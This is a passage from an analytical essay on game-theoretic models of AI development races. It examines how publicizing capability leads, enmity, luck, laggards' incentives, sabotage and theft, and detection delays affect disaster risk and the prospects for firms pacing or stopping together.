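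At low enmity, public information can be safer than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues show in the body of their report. With µ still at 1.5 but enmity halved to 0.5, the average risk is 0.33 with private information and 0.30 with public information. With enmity at 0.2 and µ at 0.5, the risk is 0.72 with private information and 0.35 with public information. That reduction is far larger than any increase public information can cause in a two-team race.

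The reversal happens because lower enmity improves safety much more when the gap is public. In that case the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so with enmity at 0.2, a gap of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Under private information, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises safety only from *x*/2 to *x*/1.2. The weakest teams still take few precautions even when enmity is low, because they almost never win and so lose almost nothing by cutting safety.

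Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing where both enmity and µ are low, and more secrecy where either is higher. They add that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust needed for an agreement.

### One leader and one gap

These averages describe a race before anyone knows who is ahead. A company deciding whether to publicize its lead already knows its own capability and may have a fair idea of the gap, so it needs to know what publicity would do in its own case.

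Suppose again that there are two teams, with µ at 1.5, enmity at 1 and the leader's capability at 1.4. Under private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 whatever its rival's capability, so the risk of disaster is 0.3. If both capabilities are public and the rival's is 0.2, the gap is 1.2, so the leader chooses complete safety and the risk falls to 0. If the rival's is 1.2, the gap is only 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8.

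Publicity makes the race safer if the rival's capability is below 0.7, half the leader's, and more dangerous if it is above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, publicity makes no difference to the danger. When enmity is lower, publicity makes the race safer even with a smaller lead. At an enmity of 0.5, the required lead is about 0.47 instead of 0.7.

If a leader at 1.4 loses nothing by being careful and faces a rival equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.4, publicity would reduce the risk in half of all cases but raise the average risk from 0.3 to about 0.36. Publicity can lower this leader's risk by at most 0.3, because the risk cannot fall below 0, but it can raise it by as much as 0.7 if the rival turns out to be level. The warning in *Racing to the precipice* is about this average, and it gives leaders a strong reason to hide a small lead but no reason to hide a large one.

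With more than two teams, the gap that matters is between the first and the second. If a third team at 0.2 joins the race between 1.4 and 1.2, the leader's risk under private information rises to 0.53 because competition is stiffer, while under public information it stays at 0.8. The leader may be far ahead of most competitors and still have to cut safety because of one. An AI company that measures its lead against the average rival, or against the country it most wants to discourage, could therefore misjudge the effect of publicizing it.

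Publicity in the model is also more complete than it usually is in practice. A real display reveals only the leader's capability, so the laggard may know that the race is close while the leader does not, a situation that none of the model's three conditions covers.

The teams in this model also draw no conclusions from a rival's silence, unlike the follower in Gill's model. If leaders published their capabilities only when the gap was large, a rival that heard nothing would have reason to suspect that the gap was small. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same simplification in their extension of this model and suggest that future work let states choose what to disclose.

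### The cliff at the finish line

In the 2013 model, the team that is ahead wins for certain, even if its lead is only a millionth of a point. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay on races between AI developers, argues that such a rule drives the race to the bottom in simple models. In its example, two players have equal resources, and whoever spends more on capability wins. A player that is just behind can gain the whole prize by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capability, so each player keeps undercutting the other. The essay compares this abrupt change of winner to a cliff, and notes that the 2013 model contains a very similar one.

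The essay then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that extra spending on capability only gradually improves the chance of winning. A player should now move resources out of safety only if

(percentage fall in the chance that its own AI is safe) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the fraction of expected value it would lose if its rival won instead. Suppose a developer could cancel a round of tests. Its AI would be 3 percent less likely to be safe, and its chance of winning would rise by 4 percent. The ratio is 0.75, so the developer should cancel the tests only if a rival's victory would cost it more than three-quarters of the value of winning. At the cliff, by contrast, the rise in the chance of winning is so large for such a small cut that the ratio is almost zero, and even mild enmity justifies the cut.

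This helps explain why ignorance makes the race safer in the 2013 model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability doesn't know where the cliff is, so a small cut in safety only slightly raises its chance of winning. When capabilities are public, both teams know exactly where the cliff is. Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, made this argument in a comment on the essay. He thought such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that is second to market can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that a little more information about competitors is probably not a problem.

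Another commenter thought that the pressure on developers comes mainly from steady rewards. On this view, a race has hundreds of rounds, and in each one a developer gains money and power in proportion to its investment in capability. A company with nothing profitable to show cannot hire a large research team for the next round. If so, removing the cliff stops close rivals from undercutting each other, but developers still have a constant reason to spend less on safety. Publicity could affect that pressure, for example by drawing investors to whoever appears to be ahead.

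### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the slope into a formal model. Their version has two states, with the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity as before, but the state with the higher score no longer always wins. If a state leads by *d* in score, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance, whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain and the model turns back into the 2013 one.

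Two exactly level rivals show the difference most clearly. In the 2013 model, if they know they are level, the gap is 0, the winner takes no precautions at all, and disaster is certain. With luck, a small cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by only ε*m*/4. Against an equally careful rival that is worth ε*m*/4 × *es*, and it costs ε/2, just as in the case without information. The two balance when

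*s* = 2/(*m* × *e*),

again with a cap of 1. With enmity at 1 and decisiveness at 6, the rivals choose a safety level of one-third. At a decisiveness of 2 or less, they take every precaution even though each knows that the other is level.

Luck also changes the outcome for the leader at 1.4. With enmity at 1 and both capabilities public, solving the model numerically gives these risks of disaster:

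| Decisiveness, *m* | Rival at 1.2 | Rival at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| No luck | 0.80 | 0 |

When luck has little effect on who wins, a rival is extremely dangerous if it is close to the leader and almost harmless if it is far behind. When luck matters a great deal, a close rival is no more dangerous than a distant one, because neither side gains much by cutting safety. A distant rival then adds some danger, because it is less careful than the leader and occasionally wins.

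Luck therefore raises the risk by letting careless laggards win more often, but lowers it by making cutting safety less rewarding. Under public information, the second effect is strong among close rivals, where the danger was greatest. They were cutting safety because a small advantage would settle the race, and they stop when it no longer does. Under private information, states do not know whether they are close. In most pairings the gap is wide enough that a little luck hardly changes who wins, so they have less reason to stop cutting safety. Weak states stay careless for longer as luck matters more, and some of them win races they would otherwise have lost.

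Public information is safer than private information once luck matters enough. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is riskier when *m* is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. When *m* is close to 0, every state takes full precautions and information makes no difference. Having no information is no more dangerous than having private information at any level of decisiveness.

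Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort races by the size of the gap between rivals. They expect secrecy to be safer than openness when the gap is small, and openness to be safer when it is large. They illustrate the four combinations of gap size and openness with cases that include the missile race and the Space Race.

### A misprinted condition and a fragile threshold

Emery-Xu and colleagues also state when public information is riskier in a race without luck. Their condition, which appears both in their August 2023 draft and in the journal version of that November, is

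µ > ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*).

The 2013 formulas give a square where this has a cube. For two teams with µ at least *e* + 1, the average risk is *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²) under public information and (*e* + 1)²/(3µ²) under private information. The first is larger when

µ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

With enmity at 0.5, the correct threshold is about 1.67, but the printed one is about 2.42. At µ = 2, between the two thresholds, the average risk is 0.23 with public information and 0.19 with private information. The printed condition wrongly excludes this case, so it makes the information hazard look rarer than it is.

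Even the corrected condition applies only when µ is at least *e* + 1. Below that, the private-information formula is different. When enmity is 1, private and public information are equally risky up to µ = 1, and public information is riskier at all higher values of µ.

The decisiveness threshold of about 6 is fragile for a related reason. At the values behind it, µ = 1.44 and enmity *e* = 0.9, the 2013 formulas give an average risk of about 0.495 under both conditions, so the two are almost equally risky without luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues mark this point on the draft's graph and mention in a note that public-information risk declines slightly once *m* passes 20. Public information is riskier above the threshold, but the difference disappears as luck vanishes. With enmity at 0.5 and the same µ, public information is safer even without luck. The threshold of 6 therefore applies to one pair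 of values, and a company or government could not use it as a test for a real race.

### How decisive a race over AI might be

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. They suggest using competitors' confidence about the pace of research, since people who can predict progress probably also expect extra effort to reliably produce it. By that standard, the race becomes more decisive as a technology matures, so openness that was safe early on could become dangerous later.

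In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against exaggerating how certain progress in AI was. They gave large language models as an example and cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. That example now looks dated, given the models' later success with open mathematical problems. The leading developers also now improve on one shared method, which suggests fairly high decisiveness by Emery-Xu and colleagues' criteria. But a shared method does not guarantee that the company slightly ahead today will be first to reach a much more distant goal.

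Their warning suggests that publicity can also change competitors' beliefs about decisiveness, which influence how much safety they give up. If a company shows that more computing power reliably produces better results, its rivals learn about the gap and also learn that extra effort is likely to help them. In the table for the leader at 1.4, changing both sides' beliefs from *m* = 2 to *m* = 6 would raise the planned risk against a close rival from 0.04 to 0.64, with no change in the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a state that doubts decisiveness is high might cut safety if it thinks its rival believes it is. They leave this case to future work, and their model assumes that both states know *m*.

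### How much weight the models can bear

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call it unrealistic to assume, as the 2013 model does, that the higher score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that is behind might run dangerous tests of its own, so they also study races in which the loser's safety level affects the risk of disaster. With no information and enmity at 1, a state's safety level is proportional to the winner's share of responsibility for safety. If winner and loser each contribute half, any safety level that was below the cap falls by half, because each state leaves part of the safety work to the other.

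Leading AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close rivals. That investment is evidence against the extreme case, in which close rivals take almost no precautions. It is much weaker evidence that they take enough precautions, because a laboratory can fund safety research and still cut short the tests that delay a release.

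The summary ends with a warning "against updating too strongly on any specific model (including our own!)" and encourages readers to test the assumptions against real races. Armstrong and colleagues also became more cautious. Their 2016 abstract makes their advice conditional on the results surviving in more realistic models, a qualification that the 2013 abstract lacks.

Both models also treat the race as a single decision. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a study of when competing AI firms stop advancing, notes that the question of what firms can observe about each other over time does not arise in such a static race. In a real race, a leader that reveals a large lead and then uses it for testing gives the laggard time to respond. The lead that allowed complete safety may shrink while the tests are still running, and the leader would then have to reconsider how much safety its lead allows.

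## What rivals do when they learn they are far behind and stay in the race

A large gap that both sides know about lets the leader take every precaution but does not make the laggard careful. In the race models without luck, the leader can choose a safety level of 1 once the gap is at least as large as enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the laggard's safety level is then 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0.9, the laggard's safety level is 0.1, so its system would cause a disaster nine times in ten if it ran. In the model this disaster never happens, because the laggard always loses and only the winner's system can do harm.

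### How far a laggard cuts its safety

The level 1 − *e* comes from comparing victory with defeat. A laggard values its own victory at *s*, the chance that its system works, and a completely safe victory by the leader at 1 − *e*. If *s* fell below 1 − *e*, the laggard would be better off losing than winning, so it never cuts safety that far. Its safety level approaches 1 − *e* as luck disappears. If luck plays no part at all, the laggard loses whatever it does, so no safety level is better for it than another.

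Learning of a large gap can make a laggard either less careful or more careful. When a team knows only its own capability, *x*, its safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*). Once it knows that it is far behind, the level is 1 − *e*. The news therefore makes it less careful if

*x* > 1 − *e*².

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4 and the laggard's is 0.5. When the laggard learns of the gap, its safety level falls from 0.26 to 0.10 if enmity is 0.9, but rises from 0.33 to 0.50 if enmity is 0.5. Learning that the leader is far enough ahead to be careful makes losing less bad for the laggard, but this matters much only to a laggard with fairly low enmity.

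Luck gives the laggard some chance of winning, and its carelessness then matters. Suppose its chance of winning is *p*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises that chance by *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × ε, where *m* is decisiveness. Each extra bit of chance is worth the difference between winning and losing, *s* − (1 − *e*) × the leader's safety level. The cut costs *p* × ε, because it does harm only if the laggard wins. The gain equals the cost when

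*s* = (1 − *e*) × the leader's safety level + 1/(*m*(1 − *p*)).

The model gives these results when the leader is at 1.4, the laggard is at 0.2 and enmity is at 0.9. The leader takes every precaution in all four rows.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Laggard's safety level | Laggard's chance of winning | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
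| No luck | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The laggard is least careful when it is least likely to win, so its carelessness hardly affects the overall risk. Even at a decisiveness of 6, where its system would fail almost three times in four, the overall risk is only 0.04. This reassuring result depends on the assumption that a losing system never runs.

### When losers can also cause disasters

In the version of the model where a loser's tests can also cause a disaster, Emery-Xu and colleagues treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. The winner's weight ranges from 1, as in the original model, to one half, where both levels count equally.

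Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger rises as the loser's precautions count for more in overall safety, whether states have no information, private information or public information. The public-information result rests on simulations with enmity at 0.9, maximum capability at 1.44 and decisiveness at 5 or 10. The danger rises partly because the loser is usually the weaker state and takes fewer precautions, which lowers the average level of safety. States also leave part of the safety work to each other, which they compare with air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because a country keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

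These results cover all possible pairs of rivals. A laggard that is far behind can react quite differently, because its own tests can now spoil a defeat that it might have found tolerable. Suppose that both sides matter equally and the leader takes every precaution. If the laggard is also fully careful, it loses safely and gets 1 − *e*. If it abandons all its precautions, overall safety falls to one half, but it gains a chance, *p*, of winning. The gamble pays if

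*p* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With enmity at 0.9, the laggard abandons all its precautions only if doing so gives it more than a one in nine chance of winning. In the race between 1.4 and 0.2, its chance would be roughly 20 percent at a decisiveness of 6, so it takes the gamble and the overall risk rises from 0.04 to 0.52. At a decisiveness of 20, its chance would be less than 2 percent, so it takes every precaution and the risk falls to 0. With enmity at 0.5 or below, the laggard never abandons all its precautions. With enmity at 1, it gambles however small the chance, because it values a safe defeat no more than a disaster.

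A leader would therefore do better to show a lead that looks impossible to close than one that looks merely large. When losers can cause disasters, a laggard with a slim hope of winning is the most dangerous, and publicity that leaves it that hope can do more harm than silence. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related pattern under private information. When enmity is below 1 and losers' tests matter, the weakest states take more care and moderately strong ones become the riskiest.

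### Why a capable laggard may act too soon

In these models, every competitor acts once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 preliminary draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. It finds that a gap between them can be more dangerous than a tie, but only when enmity is high and the laggard already has technology that might work.

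Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Both states always know each other's level. A state at level 1 or 2 can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but a state's newest version is the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. The payoff is 0 for winning and −*e* for losing, and a disaster gives both states −1.

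Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The laggard can deploy only its newest version, at full risk. If it waited until it reached level 2, it could deploy an equally effective version much more safely. Its choice depends on whether it thinks it will reach level 2 before the leader wins.

One of the draft's charts uses a disaster risk of 11 percent for each attempt with a state's newest version and 1 percent for each attempt with an older one. Suppose the laggard's newest version is an older one for the leader, and an attempt with it has a 14 percent chance of ending the race through either victory or disaster, which is within the chart's range. If the laggard's attempt ends the race, it ends in disaster about 79 percent of the time (11/14), compared with about 7 percent (1/14) for an attempt by the leader with the same version.

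With enmity at 0.9, the laggard expects to lose about 0.9 by waiting, since the leader will almost certainly finish first. If it makes its own attempt and that attempt ends the race, it loses 0.79 on average, so it prefers to gamble. At the chart's slow rate of progress, the model gives an overall disaster risk of about 41 percent. If the laggard catches up, both states use the safer version and the risk drops to 7 percent.

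With enmity at 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up. The gap is very slightly safer than the tie because only one state is taking risks while both continue to learn. The gap is safer by a wider margin in another of the draft's examples, which has faster progress and enmity at 0.3. There, if a state's newest version is risky enough, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and the overall risk is about 4 percent, compared with 9 percent after the laggard catches up.

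In Stafford and colleagues' model, the effect of a gap depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker version of the technology ends the race. Under the conditions of their proof, a gap is riskier than a tie if this product is above a certain threshold, and safer if it is somewhat below. If the product is very low, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and the risk is 0. So a laggard waits if it is friendly or has nothing worth deploying. They compare the dangerous case to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. They add that the leader may respond by taking more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

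They suggest that other countries could reduce the danger either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader move so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. They also warn against applying this too generally and think lowering enmity may work better. A leader that wants to calm a desperate laggard might share its safety research, but this can fail in the same model. In the example with enmity at 0.3, lowering the disaster risk of a state's newest version from 21 to 16 percent per attempt leads both states to deploy their newest versions immediately, which raises the overall risk from about 4 to 17 percent.

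Both states know about the gap from the beginning, so the model cannot be used to compare a laggard that knows its position with one that does not. It supports a warning about large gaps between hostile and capable rivals, but whether revealing such a gap makes matters worse depends on what the laggard would otherwise have believed.

### An experiment on falling behind

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more at once:

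| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk.

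The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a separate test of each player's taste for gambling would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development in about 56 percent of decisions in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the earlier results, and the share in that group was 64 percent.

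The clearest other pattern they found was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafe development (the probability of choosing unsafe divided by the probability of choosing safe) by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). This estimate applies to players who had themselves just chosen safe development and whose position was average.

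The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048), but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Without a control for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just chosen unsafe development were instead slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, position has no clear effect.

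The registration had also specified a different statistical method, which allows for differences between groups. With that method, the effects of the rival's choice (*p* = 0.057) and of position (*p* = 0.064) are both just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. The evidence for copying is still more convincing than the evidence for an effect of position, because copying appears strongly in every version of the main analysis that includes it.

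The design makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's character. Players fell behind only by choosing safe development more often than their rivals, so a player who was one step behind had made two more safe choices than the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that past choices shape later positions and that their estimates do not isolate causes. The gaps were also small. After five rounds, a player who had always chosen safe development could be at most 2.5 steps behind.

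A player who expected to lose had another reason to choose unsafe development, because it paid more in every round and a loser could not suffer a setback. One player's setback also could not harm the other. The laggards in the experiment were therefore more like those in the original race model, whose systems never run, than like a company whose failed test could hurt everyone.

The experiment cannot show whether publicizing a lead discourages or provokes a rival. All players saw both positions after every round, so there were no uninformed laggards to compare with the informed ones. Players also could not quit to save effort or money, which ruled out the clearest form of discouragement. A better test would assign the gaps at random, show them to only some of the pairs and let players leave the race with part of their earnings.

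### Stealing the leader's work or sabotaging it

A laggard can also try to catch up by stealing the leader's work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to produce the material and build the weapon, whereas stolen software can be useful much sooner. Stafford and colleagues note that a thief who copies a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself. Much the same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, though the thief also needs enough computing power to run the model.

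Theft can narrow the gap without making the laggard safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up becomes more careful because it has learned how to get the same performance at lower risk. But a thief could run a system as powerful as the leader's while knowing no more than before about how it fails. The model does not cover this case. Publicizing the lead makes theft more tempting because it shows that the leader has something worth stealing.

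If the laggard can neither catch up nor steal what it needs, it may try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this response. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it.

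"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states will try to stop one another from gaining dominance through AI. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and then secretly interfere with the training of its models. If this failed, it could openly attack the power supply or the data centres, first through computer networks and eventually with weapons. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, a state that sees it is behind threatens sabotage rather than quitting, and the leader may have to slow down. The paper recommends that governments make the likely steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

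In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough for deterrence to work. He says a government that counts a rival's chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods. It could also mistake ordinary research for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause.

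A public demonstration would remove some of this uncertainty, but it could confirm a rival's fears. An exaggerated claim is especially risky, because a rival might believe it and sabotage a project that was never close to success.

The best-known cases of sabotage against weapons programmes only weakly support the fear that a laggard would attack a leader. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but it delayed the programme without ending it. In that case, states that were ahead attacked one that was behind. A laggard would have to attack a stronger opponent and expect retaliation. It might still do so if it thought losing would be worse, and it would have a reason to attack early if it expected the leader's systems to become able to defend themselves soon.

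## Openness about capabilities as a basis for slowing down together

A leader may also reveal its capabilities because it wants to slow down and needs its rivals to do the same. A company might be willing to take more time over safety if its competitors did too, but slowing down is risky if it cannot see what they are doing. Calls in 2026 to pace AI development faced this problem.

A leader that wants its rivals to quit must prove that its systems have at least a certain level of capability, which a single demonstration can do. To reassure rivals, it must instead prove that it has nothing better in reserve and is not still advancing. No demonstration can prove this, because a company can always show one system and hide a stronger one. Rivals need continuing access to the leader's internal progress, since a company that paused in March could start again in April.

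### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

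There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disasters, can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

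In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up rather than quitting. If safety is not too far behind, the leader eventually slows down or pauses to let this happen, giving up its lead in exchange for a safer future. The two firms then advance together at the same speed as the threshold.

With a constant hazard, two comparisons determine which equilibria exist. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the rival will race anyway, a firm that races instead of pacing gains (1 − *g*)α in growth, because it suffers from its rival's progress either way. Three cases follow:

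- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible.
- If it is between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The middle case is where a firm's expectations about its rival matter most. Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, so that the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and let the hazard be 0.9. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, which gives it about 35 percent more profit. Its prospects, per unit of current profit, are:

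| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows until the rival catches up, then paces | Catches up, then paces | 0.370 |
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

The leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. One way to support that expectation is a threat that if either firm races, both will race forever after. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

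### How hidden progress undermines pacing

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm's rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in that time. Its rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap, so the first firm keeps its extra profits until a disaster occurs.

With a constant hazard, *h*, and a discount rate, *r*, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

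1/*k* − exp(−*kL*) × (1/*k* − 1/*m*),

where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + *h* and *m* = *r* − α + β + *h*. This value rises with the lag. In the example, permanent pacing is worth 0.4, so pacing can last only if cheating is worth no more than that. The longest lag that allows it depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
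| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units do not correspond to months or years, so the table cannot be used to estimate how much secrecy a real agreement could survive. It does show that secrecy matters when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because even a short lag then ruins pacing. If the hazard is very high, each firm prefers to pace regardless of what its rival is doing in secret.

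Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest using embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company to track its research. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible example. An evaluator could report how capable the internal models are without explaining how the company built them, which would limit the spillover. This openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag.

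### Why faster detection can make firms less willing to stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July 2026, considers two equally advanced firms that move at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both eventually stop. They reach a point where either would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

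The paper then models slower detection and weaker trust. A firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The delay averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Each firm also thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops. The measure of trust is the odds that the rival is rational (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't).

In the paper's main example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Cooperation is possible even if each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational (trust odds of 0.09), because each can expect 10 per unit of current profit if both stop, compared with about 1.18 if both race forever.

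Suppose rational firms are expected to stop today. A firm that stops receives 10 if its rival stops as well, but only 0.74 if the rival never stops and pulls further ahead. Alternatively, the firm can keep racing and stop only when it learns that its rival has stopped. This protects it against a rival that never stops, since it then receives 1.18 instead of 0.74, a gain of 0.436 before rounding. But if the rival has in fact stopped, the firm has prolonged the danger for no good reason, which costs it 5/(ω + 0.6). It should stop today only if

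odds × 5/(ω + 0.6) ≥ 0.436.

If a firm would be slow to learn that its rival had stopped, it loses a lot by waiting to find out, so it stops without waiting. With faster news, a firm loses little by waiting, so each firm free rides, leaving the other to take the risk of stopping first. Neither firm gets the news it is waiting for, because neither stops.

Still faster detection gives firms another way to stop. A firm can stop first, without expecting its rival to stop at the same moment, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. The expected values at trust odds of 0.09 show both effects:

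| Detection rate (average delay) | Stop together | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3.3) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 (1) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (0.4) | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

At a rate of 0.3, firms do better by stopping together than by waiting, so a joint stop can hold. At a rate of 1, waiting is better than stopping together, and stopping first is still worse than racing. Between rates of about 0.43 and 1.79, rational firms never stop in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Above 1.79, a joint stop still cannot hold, but stopping first is better than racing, so one firm can stop and the other can follow.

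This recovery is only partial. At a rate of 2.5, the paper's formula guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 75 percent. The firms do better if they agree in advance which will stop first. In practice, the leader may be the natural choice because it can lose some ground without falling behind, although neither firm leads in this model.

With these values, the breakdown also occurs only when the trust odds are between about 0.07 and 0.13, or roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that the rival is rational. With more trust than that, the firms have some way to stop at every detection rate. With odds below about 0.05, no detection rate is high enough for them to stop. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values for illustration, so we can infer little about AI companies from the range. The free-riding problem could still affect a real agreement, because a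 company that can check on its rivals quickly has less reason to stop before they do.

A leader might also publicize how dangerous its systems are, and the two papers differ on the effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard favours pacing because slowing down lets safety catch up. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a case in which systems already built remain dangerous after firms stop, and safety never catches up. There, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less of a future to protect. Evidence of danger is therefore more likely to slow rivals who believe a pause would make the technology safer.

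### Trading one technology for another

In both of these models, firms that slow down together end up level. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, lets the leader keep its lead. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

Two states research AI, and each discovery is useful in itself. Any discovery might also be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race with a prize for the winner and a loss for the other side. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. They can strike a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing.

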